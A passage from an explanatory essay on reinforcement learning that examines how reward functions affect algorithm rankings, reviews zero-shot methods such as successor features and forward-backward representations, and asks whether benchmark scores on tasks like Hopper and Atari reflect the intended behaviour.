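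For example, suppose μ is 5, σ is 10 and the network's normalised output for some state is 2. Its prediction is 10 × 2 + 5 = 25. A few large rewards then raise μ to 15 and σ to 50. Without an adjustment, the same output would give a prediction of 50 × 2 + 15 = 115, although the agent has learned nothing new about this state. PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes 0.2, which keeps the prediction at 50 × 0.2 + 15 = 25.

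van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 games. With PopArt and unclipped rewards it did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of them. The median difference was close to zero, but individual games changed a great deal. Scores rose sharply on Centipede and Gopher and fell substantially on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent began to hunt ghosts. The change to the reward had altered what the agent learned to do.

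*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) comes closer to testing a ranking. Here a single agent learned all 57 games. The study compared IMPALA, a method for training on many machines at once, with IMPALA plus PopArt. Scores are medians across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance:

| Reward | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | about 60% | 110% |
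| Unclipped | close to 0% | 101% |

PopArt outperformed plain IMPALA with both clipped and unclipped rewards, so their ranking did not change. But a researcher who had seen only the clipped results would have judged plain IMPALA a reasonable choice, even though it failed with unclipped rewards.

PopArt's ranking against other methods depended on the rest of the agent. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) tested it in an agent whose training data contained highly rewarding states from the start, and it did significantly worse than a method that compresses the target values. One such method replaces a value x with roughly √(x + 1) − 1, which turns 1,600 into 39 and 25 into 4.1. Large values stay larger than small ones, but the range shrinks. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression later became the dominant way to handle unclipped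 Atari rewards.

### The best reward depends on the algorithm

In the game Time Pilot, the agent trained on unclipped rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards instead of the actual game score ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which left them planning only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

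Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had turned this possibility into a formal problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). In simplified notation, the best training reward is

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, and A(R) is the behaviour that algorithm A learns from it. F scores that behaviour by what the designer cares about, E averages the score over chance and over the environments the agent might meet, and argmax picks the R with the highest average. An algorithm that always found the best policy could use F as its reward, if F can be written as a reward function. Real algorithms have limited time, memory and foresight, so a different reward may lead them to better behaviour. The best reward also depends on A, so a different algorithm may need a different reward.

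*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how strong this dependence is in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world that Singh and colleagues introduced. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. At each of 200 steps the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

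The reward in this experiment depends on two facts only, whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. A designer could simply copy the task score:

| State | Reward that copies the task score | Reward that Singh and his co-authors found best for their version |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
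| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward on the right makes being hungry slightly less bad when the agent has drunk, which encourages it to go for water first.

Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They removed combinations that obviously encouraged the agent to stay at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each and added up the task score over all 2,000 training episodes. Then they repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. Deep learning algorithms take longer to train, so for these they used 107 reward functions written by experts.

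They compared two lists of results using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs of reward functions whose results are in the same order in both lists, minus the share whose results are in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| What differed | Reward functions | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
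| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C or Double DQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| Double DQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A τ of 0.07 means that about 53 or 54 pairs in every 100 were in the same order, hardly more than chance. PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), which are closely related, had the highest τ. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain copy of the task score. In every other pairing of algorithms, the best reward differed.

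Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Ten agents per reward give a rough average, and τ counts a tiny difference between two good rewards as heavily as a large one. But the extreme differences persisted in repeat tests. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs with it, Q-learning's average total was between 5,000 and 20,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 for 0.8. With another reward, Double DQN's total was 232,055 and A2C's was 107. The gap narrowed when the researchers repeated that test 30 times, but it remained statistically significant.

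### From ranking rewards to ranking algorithms

Booth and colleagues ranked rewards for each algorithm, not algorithms for each reward, so τ can be low even if one algorithm is always the best. For example, if Double DQN scores 90 under one reward and 60 under another, while A2C scores 20 and 50, the two algorithms rank the rewards differently, but Double DQN scores higher than A2C under both.

In this example the reward does change the size of the lead, from 70 points to 10. That matters for a common experiment in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was useful. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. A new algorithm is at the same disadvantage on a benchmark whose designers tuned the reward using an older algorithm.

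Such tuning is normal. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 said they had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function. To observe this process, the researchers recruited 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried four rewards on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score.

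The researchers then tested all these rewards with standard versions of Double DQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. This was true for 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layouts. One of them rejected a reward that earned 138,092 with Double DQN and chose one that earned 1,031. The rejected reward used values up to 1 and the chosen one up to 100, so scale may explain much of the difference.

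The 68% figure can include small differences, because "clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per 200-step episode. The participants also had no reason to look for a reward that worked with several algorithms, since their bonus depended on the one they had chosen. The figure shows that ordinary tuning often produces rewards that suit one setup, which a benchmark designer would need to avoid.

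Sixteen of the 30 participants also made a simpler mistake, submitting a reward whose best policy failed at the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most had given each state a number to match how good they thought it was. One person gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. Under this reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

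Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards. The first states the task and stays fixed. The second is a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate, which researchers may tune. Each algorithm can then learn from whatever reward suits it, and researchers compare the algorithms by how well they do on the fixed reward.

### Algorithms that succeed on many rewards

The best evidence for generality comes from algorithms that work on many tasks without tuning. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues report that their algorithm, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 learns to predict what will happen in its environment, including the rewards, and trains its policy on the predicted sequences of events.

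Two of DreamerV3's features deal with reward scale. It predicts rewards on a roughly logarithmic scale, ln(x + 1) for a positive reward x, so 1,600 becomes 7.4 and 25 becomes 3.3. It converts the predictions back before using them, so large rewards still count for more than small ones. When it updates the policy, it also divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, unless that range is below 1. DreamerV3 is therefore general partly because of engineering that handles differences in reward scale, which clipping and PopArt also addressed.

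The tasks also rewarded different things, including scoring points in Atari games, making simulated robots walk, and passing twelve milestones on the way to a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The worlds changed along with the rewards, but this matters less here than it did for DDPG. Either could explain a change in ranking, but an algorithm that keeps its lead when both change has probably coped with both. However, the range of rewards limits this evidence, because a program calculated every reward from the state of a game or simulator and none depended on human judgement.

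In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer find the learning rule. Many agents learned in many environments, while a separate neural network determined how each agent updated its policy and predictions. The researchers trained this network to produce updates that led to higher rewards. A rule found on Atari games beat existing rules on those games and outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search.

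Testing on unseen benchmarks matters here because the search could have fitted the rule to its training rewards, the reverse of what Booth's participants did. The result shows that the search found a more general rule. Again, the new environments changed both the rewards and the worlds, and the rewards still came from games. An experiment on the same games with different rewards would show more directly how much the rule depends on Atari scores.

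### Generalisation research mostly varies the world

The many studies of generalisation in reinforcement learning usually test whether a trained policy can cope with unfamiliar surroundings. In Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels, an agent typically trains on 200 levels and then plays new ones without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed such benchmarks in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They listed variation in the reward function among the neglected areas and recommended building benchmarks for it.

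*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) uses the same reward function for all 20 tasks in a three-dimensional survival game. The reward is the change in the agent's energy. Eating raises it, while falls and attacks by predators lower it. The program creates a climbing task by placing food where the agent must climb to reach it, and a bridge-building task by placing a chasm between the agent and the food.

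Sharing one reward and one set of physical rules across tasks makes it more plausible that a skill learned in one task will help in another, whereas training on several Atari games at once sometimes makes an agent worse. The designers of the robotics benchmark Meta-World wrote a detailed reward for each task, and using a single reward avoids that work. But an algorithm that does well on all 20 tasks has still been tested on only one reward function.

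### What a direct test would require

Even a well-designed test has to separate the effect of the reward from everything else that affects a score. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. They also ran a single implementation ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices), and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' learning curves was statistically significant, even though the algorithm was the same. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a finding by Logan Engstrom and colleagues that small code details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

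Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but takes a lot of computing. Scott Jordan and colleagues concluded in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) that rigorous comparisons will often require too much computing to carry out. Varying the reward multiplies the number of runs. Testing four algorithms on ten rewards in five environments, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 6,000 training runs. If each run took 3 to 11 minutes, as training a deep learning agent did in Hungry Thirsty, that would be 300 to 1,100 hours of computing. Trying 20 settings for each algorithm, so that none is at a disadvantage, could multiply that by 20, and training on a modern video game would take far longer than training in Hungry Thirsty.

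Jordan and colleagues want researchers to supplement benchmarks with experiments designed to explain how algorithms behave. Pablo Samuel Castro makes a similar case in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). He thinks the field puts too much effort into showing what agents can do and too little into understanding how they learn. He also wants authors to state precisely how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem it represents. Such a statement would have to include details such as reward clipping.

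An experiment on one small benchmark could help explain why the ranking of algorithms changes with the reward. Hungry Thirsty would suit this because Booth's team has published its code and data, and the environment is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Researchers could write some rewards that share a best policy but differ in scale, density or delay, and others that reward different behaviour, then tune several algorithms equally carefully on each. If the algorithms' ranking changed only within the first group, the cause would be how they handle numbers, which methods like PopArt can fix. If it also changed with the behaviour being rewarded, a ranking from one benchmark would be weak evidence about a task with a different purpose.

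## Can an agent be trained before its reward function is known?

Researchers normally have to retrain an agent to pursue a new reward. Some have instead let an agent explore its environment without a reward from the designer, and only afterwards given it a reward function to maximise. If the agent could then succeed on any reward that anyone chose, this would be much better evidence of generality than high scores on a fixed list of benchmark rewards, because nobody could have tuned the training to suit the reward.

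Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define zero-shot reinforcement learning as a strict version of training before the reward is known. Once the reward function is given, the agent may do a little arithmetic to find its policy, but no further learning or planning. They note that the problem would be easy with unlimited computing power, since one could list every reward function to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. But even a grid of 10 squares, each with a whole-number reward from 0 to 9, has 10 billion reward functions. A practical method therefore has to use what the policies have in common. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c already knows a way from a to c.

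### Exploring without a reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) showed how much experience an agent needs if it is trained before its reward function is known, for environments with finitely many states and actions. In the exploration phase, the agent observes states but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary picked to be difficult, and has to compute a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has already collected. They studied this problem because designers who revise a reward, as GT Sophy's developers did, usually have to collect new data each time.

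Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. An existing learning method finds policies that get there.
2. The agent picks among these policies at random, follows them and records what happens.
3. From the records, the algorithm estimates how likely each next state is after every action in every state.
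4. When the real reward function arrives, a standard planning method finds a policy for it using these estimates.

The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If no policy has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being in a state at a given step, a reward of 1 for being there at that step adds at most a millionth to the expected return. Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm's records are still good enough for every reward function at once, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

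Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when the permitted error is small, the number of exploration episodes grows as

H⁵S²A / ε²

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the largest allowed gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible expected return. For a single reward known in advance, the corresponding figure is H²SA/ε².

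| Change | Episodes for every reward | Episodes for one known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many states | 4 times | 2 times |
| Twice as many actions | 2 times | 2 times |
| Episodes twice as long | 32 times | 4 times |
| Half the permitted error | 4 times | 4 times |

Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than H²S²A/ε² in the worst case. A better algorithm might need less exploration when episodes are long, but it can't avoid the extra factor of S. Intuitively, an agent with one known reward only needs to know how good the next state will be on average, while an agent that must be ready for every reward needs the probabilities of all S next states. In the Cart Pole table with 100 million states, this could require 100 million times as much exploration.

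Most of these episodes are needed only because the agent must prepare for *every* possible reward, which is wasteful if people want a large but limited set. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues for the case where the designer will ask for only N rewards. The number of episodes then grows with S instead of S², and with the logarithm of N, so going from a thousand rewards to a million only doubles it.

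The calculation can also leave out the number of states if a short list of features describes the environment well enough. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for one such setting that grows with the cube of the number of features. The methods researchers have tried on robots and video games also rely on features.

### Successor features

A feature is a number that describes something about a state or a step, such as the distance a robot has just covered. André Barreto and colleagues proposed a way to reuse features across rewards in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), building on an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

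r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The φ's are the features, and the w's are weights that set how much each feature contributes to the reward. The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it is a weighted sum of the features' discounted future totals, with the same weights. The expected values of these totals under a policy are the policy's successor features. They depend on the environment and the policy but not on the weights, so an agent can learn them before anyone has chosen a reward.

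Suppose that a delivery robot has two features, the distance covered and the change in its battery's energy. It has learned two policies, a fast one (A) and an economical one (B):

| Policy | Total distance | Total energy | Return with weights (1, 1) | Return with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

With equal weights the robot should use A, and if energy matters twice as much it should use B. The two policies are equally good when the weight on energy is 1.25. The robot can work this out without taking another step, which is the advantage Vamplew and colleagues saw in keeping rewards separate.

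The calculation can only choose between A and B, but some third policy might be better than both. In 2018, Diana Borsa and colleagues therefore trained a family of policies, one for every set of weights. During training, the algorithm draws weights at random and uses the weighted sum of the features as the reward. Once the real reward is known, the agent finds the weights that best fit its values in a sample of states and uses the matching policy. That policy is optimal if training has succeeded and the features can express the reward exactly.

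If the features cannot express the reward, the fit may be useless. For example, suppose a corridor has positions 0 to 4, and the only features are the position and a constant. The designer wants the agent to stand in the middle, so the reward is 1 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere. The best straight-line fit to the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is a flat 0.2, which makes every position look equally good to the agent.

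The states in the sample also matter. With rewards from positions 0, 1 and 2 only, the best fit is a line that rises by 0.5 per position, so the agent walks past the middle to the far end. In a corridor of five squares, a feature for each position would solve both problems if the sample covered every square. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that a continuous space would need infinitely many features to allow for every possible target.

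### Forward-backward representations

To avoid choosing features by hand, Touati and Ollivier started from a policy's successor measure, which is the time the policy will spend in each state, with later time discounted. These times give the policy's value under any reward function. With γ = 0.9, for example, the discounted steps add up to 10. If an agent will spend 6 of them in the kitchen and 4 in the hall, a reward of 1 in the kitchen and −1 in the hall is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and a reward of 2 in the hall alone is worth 8.

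A complete list of times is far too long. An environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 5,000 state-action pairs, so recording how much time each pair leads the agent to spend in every other takes 25 million numbers for a single policy. The forward-backward (FB) method replaces the list with two sets of vectors. The forward vector F summarises where the agent will probably go after an action, and the backward vector B summarises how a state can be reached. Multiplying F by B gives approximately the time the agent spends in that state, relative to how often the state occurs in the training data. With vectors of length 100, the same policy takes one million numbers instead of 25 million.

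To use the method on a reward r, the agent calculates

z = average of r(s′)B(s′) over the states s′ in its data

The agent then always chooses the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. This product approximates the action's value because it multiplies the time spent in each state by the reward there and adds up the results. The forward vectors for z describe the policy that z selects, so that policy always picks the action with the highest value under its own future behaviour, which is the condition for an optimal policy. To reach a particular state, the agent can use that state's B as z, subtracting a multiple of another state's B if it needs to avoid that state on the way.

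If F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every bounded reward. Small errors in them cause only a limited loss of return. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 in their product lowers the return by at most 3 points out of a possible 100.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man. With long enough vectors, it reached target positions about as reliably as agents designed for reaching targets. It also handled rewards that an agent trained only to reach single targets could not adapt to after training, such as going to the nearer of two targets. They showed this with example paths, not success rates. With vectors of length 25, the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its target, because short vectors blur the reward across neighbouring states.

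In Ms. Pac-Man, the backward vectors B were based only on the character's position, and the 148 goals were positions on the screen. These vectors can represent any reward that depends only on where the character is. They could not represent the game's own score, which depends on which pellets are left and whether she has caught a ghost.

### How much can one representation hold?

Whether forward-backward (FB) representations can give an optimal policy for every reward depends on the length of their vectors. Touati and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that with vectors of length d, FB is exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of d learned features. Successor features have the same limitation, but FB chooses its features itself.

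Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs vectors at least as long as the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous movements. With shorter vectors, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount. This proof does not show how common such rewards are, or whether anyone would want them.

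Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with the training. The policies depend on F, but F has to describe where those policies go, so a change in either makes the other out of date. They tested FB in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 training steps, both the predicted times and the policies still had errors. These were small, but larger than one would expect in such a tiny environment.

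The alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. In the three-state test its errors fell below one in ten million, though describing a single fixed policy is an easier task. One-step FB may miss the best policy if reaching that policy takes several rounds of improvement.

### Testing on rewards the agent has not seen

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, a standard test for agents trained before their reward is known. An agent first trains in a simulator without the task's reward, usually on a self-generated substitute such as a bonus for novelty. It then receives the task's reward and may adapt to it. The benchmark has twelve tasks for three simulated bodies, and none of the eight methods tested in the paper solved it.

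*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores on the version of the benchmark in which agents see only images. It also criticised the benchmark because the environment is almost identical before and after the agent receives a reward function. That is a serious limitation for someone who wants to put a robot in a real building, but it makes the benchmark useful for testing whether an algorithm generalises across rewards, because only the reward changes.

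Touati and colleagues used 13 tasks from the benchmark for a stricter test, in which the agent could not adapt by further training. They compared FB and ten versions of successor features with TD3, a standard algorithm that learned from the same recorded data but knew the reward from the start. With good data, FB reached 85% of TD3's score, so not knowing the reward during training lowered its score by about 15% in these simulators. Successor features based on the environment's long-range structure did well, but most of the others were inconsistent. The comparison does not show how far FB and TD3 were from the best possible policy, since neither could collect more data.

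Later results vary more. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent scores on the same benchmarks. Average scores in five of their ten test domains were as follows, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Domain | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
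| Quadruped | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Ant in a large maze | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Robot arm with one cube | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

In the last two domains, the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. HILP, which explicitly learns how far apart states are, comes first there but does poorly on Cheetah. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these all-or-nothing rewards make the domains hard for one-step FB. The domains also differ in their bodies and physics, but the table gives little evidence that one of these methods is best for all rewards.

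It's also unclear how much the more complicated methods contribute. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features by predicting what happens next, with an added term that keeps the features different from one another. This simpler method matched or beat the leading complicated ones.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained without a reward to agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which uses many reward functions so that an agent adapts quickly to a new one. The agents trained without a reward adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment but failed when the environment changed. The meta-learning agents needed many training rewards before they generalised.

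### A simulated body with 45 rewards

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied FB to the much harder problem of controlling a simulated human body whose state takes 358 numbers to describe. They call their system, Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model, meaning a single trained model that people can direct with a reward, a target pose or a movement to copy.

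Unguided exploration rarely produces useful movements in a body like this, so the researchers added about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people. A second network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and training favoured movements that this network classified as human. The recordings contain no rewards, but they bias the agent strongly towards some kinds of behaviour before it is given a task.

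The researchers then tested the agent on 45 reward functions, and trained TD3 from scratch on each of them for comparison:

| Method | Average return | Trained separately on each reward? |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 249.7 | yes |
| Meta Motivo, larger version | 179.9 | no |
| Meta Motivo, standard version | 151.7 | no |
| ASE, an earlier method that also uses recordings | 105.7 | no |

Averaged over the tasks, the standard version of Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's score and the larger version reached 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3, because its figure uses the best of five training runs, while the standard version's is an average of five. The standard version took about 12 seconds to find and carry out a policy for a new reward.

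Fifty people also watched clips of TD3 and Meta Motivo attempting the same tasks. They judged that the two succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, despite TD3's higher returns, so an agent can score well below another on the written reward and still look as successful to people. Meta Motivo looked more human in 83% of the comparisons and TD3 in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the rewards leave out much of what makes a movement natural, and that the recordings supply it. Only Meta Motivo had recordings, so the ratings are evidence for the value of human data, not for training without a reward.

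Meta Motivo had trouble with tasks unlike the recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a related model in simulation and ran it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. This model had similar limits, but the robot followed rewards for moving at a given speed, raising its wrists, and sitting or crouching. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up.

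Li and colleagues checked these abilities on the real robot by watching it perform a few selected tasks. In simulation, they measured how much performance fell when they prepared the model for real conditions, where the robot senses less of its own state and the physics is uncertain. This deployable model scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information and fixed physics, but only 2.5% lower on copying movements. They attribute some of the difference to rewards that are zero most of the time, which means small mistakes can lower the score sharply.

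*I-BFM* (2026) extends the same approach by including objects in the learned representation, so that a reward can specify tasks in which the humanoid handles them. *P-BFM* (2026) extends it by adding a depth camera and leaving the terrain out of the backward vectors. A reward written for flat ground then produces the same z on rough ground, and the policy uses the camera to adjust its steps. This partly addresses the problem of changing environments, for rewards that concern only the robot's body.

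### Who writes the rewards that arrive later?

Researchers train the agent without the test rewards, but they usually have a good idea of what those rewards will be. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) lists the tasks in a widely used set: stand, walk, run and flip for one body; stand, roll, roll fast, jump and escape for another; and reach each of four corners in two other domains. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) still used 16 tasks in four domains of this kind. Tirinzoni and colleagues designed their 45 rewards to bring out a range of movements. Such rewards are calculated from positions, speeds and heights, which the state already includes.

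Designers sometimes include part of the reward from the start. Li and colleagues added penalties during training for behaviour that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. This is sensible engineering, but it means the designers specified some of the intended behaviour before the agent was given a task.

A reward that comes from people would be a harder test. Bagot and Lefort (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, observe that current methods need a set of states, each labelled with a reward. When the reward is a user's direct reaction, no such set exists, and the agent has to act to find out what the user likes. They propose using the pretrained model to choose what to try. Touati and Ollivier had earlier suggested fitting a reward model to some observed rewards and using it to label the stored states.

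The 50 people who watched Meta Motivo could have supplied that kind of reward, but the researchers used their judgements only to evaluate the finished agent. The raters also judged whole clips, while FB needs a reward for each state. Someone would have to fit a model that converts a clip's rating, such as "natural", into rewards for individual states, and the learned features would have to be able to represent those rewards.

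## Does a high benchmark score mean the agent did what people wanted?

People who watched Meta Motivo and TD3 thought they succeeded about equally often, although TD3 had much higher returns. A score can be a poor measure of success for two reasons. In some environments, almost any reward leads an agent to the intended behaviour, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent learned the goal from its reward. In others, the reward function describes the wrong behaviour, so an agent that maximises it does something its designers did not want.

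### Standing still on Hopper

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, shows how an agent can score points without learning the goal. In Gymnasium, the reward for each step is

r = 1 + v − 0.001(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The 1 is the bonus for staying up, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the torques at the three joints, each between −1 and 1. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends as soon as the robot falls. The torque penalty is never more than 0.003 per step, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns between 997 and 1,000 points. To earn 3,000, it has to move forward at about 2 metres per second.

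*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. In the version it examines, the agent's reward is −log(1 − D), so the agent gets more reward for behaving like the expert.

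In one test, the agent learned from an untrained discriminator with D fixed at 0.5. It received a reward of log 2, about 0.69, on every step and had no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000 on Hopper's real reward, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

The constant reward worked because falling ends the episode. An agent that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 693 points, compared with 69 for one that falls after 100 steps, so the agent learns to stay up. Hopper's real reward includes a point for every step the agent stays up, so an imitation method that scores 1,000 may have learned nothing from its expert.

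When an agent should finish a task quickly, a reward that is always positive encourages it to take longer, like the constant added in the five-step example. Kostrikov and colleagues tested GAIL's positive reward on a simulated arm with 600 human demonstrations, and the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations. It learned quickly once the researchers changed the algorithm to also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends, so that finishing early no longer meant giving up all further reward.

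### Playing Atari out of curiosity

Many Atari games also help an agent along. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without ever giving them the game's score. The reward was a measure of surprise:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the agent's action, φ turns a screen into a list of features, and f predicts the features of the next screen. If f predicts (2, 5) and the next screen's features are (2, 8), the reward is 3² = 9. The predictions improve with practice, so familiar events bring less and less reward and the agent has to look for new ones.

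The researchers also hid the end of each episode from the agent. They explain that otherwise a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some games, such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Their agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

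Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when φ came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken, and in 70% when φ came from an untrained, random network. In some games, their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. Breakout suits curiosity because each brick the player hits earns points and, by disappearing, makes the pattern on the screen more complicated.

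Random play is a low standard, so 75% does not mean that the agents played most games well. In a few, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random. Curiosity can also distract an agent that can produce its own surprises, as Burda and colleagues showed in a maze with a television that the agent controlled. They suggest that curiosity works in so many games because designers are good at guiding players through them. If so, Atari scores partly measure how well an agent follows the designers' guidance, which it can do without knowing what earns points.

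### Recorded data can make up for a wrong reward

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A researcher can therefore overwrite the rewards without changing anything else.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, with either zero or the average reward of its dataset. On many tasks, policies trained on these replacements did as well as or better than policies trained on the true rewards. The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered far more than the rewards. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), tested four common algorithms and found that a trivial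 reward often produced expert performance when all the recordings came from experts.

The rewards did matter in Maze2D, where a constant reward made performance much worse. The recordings show an agent travelling to many randomly chosen places, so an agent trained on them needs the reward to learn which one to go to.

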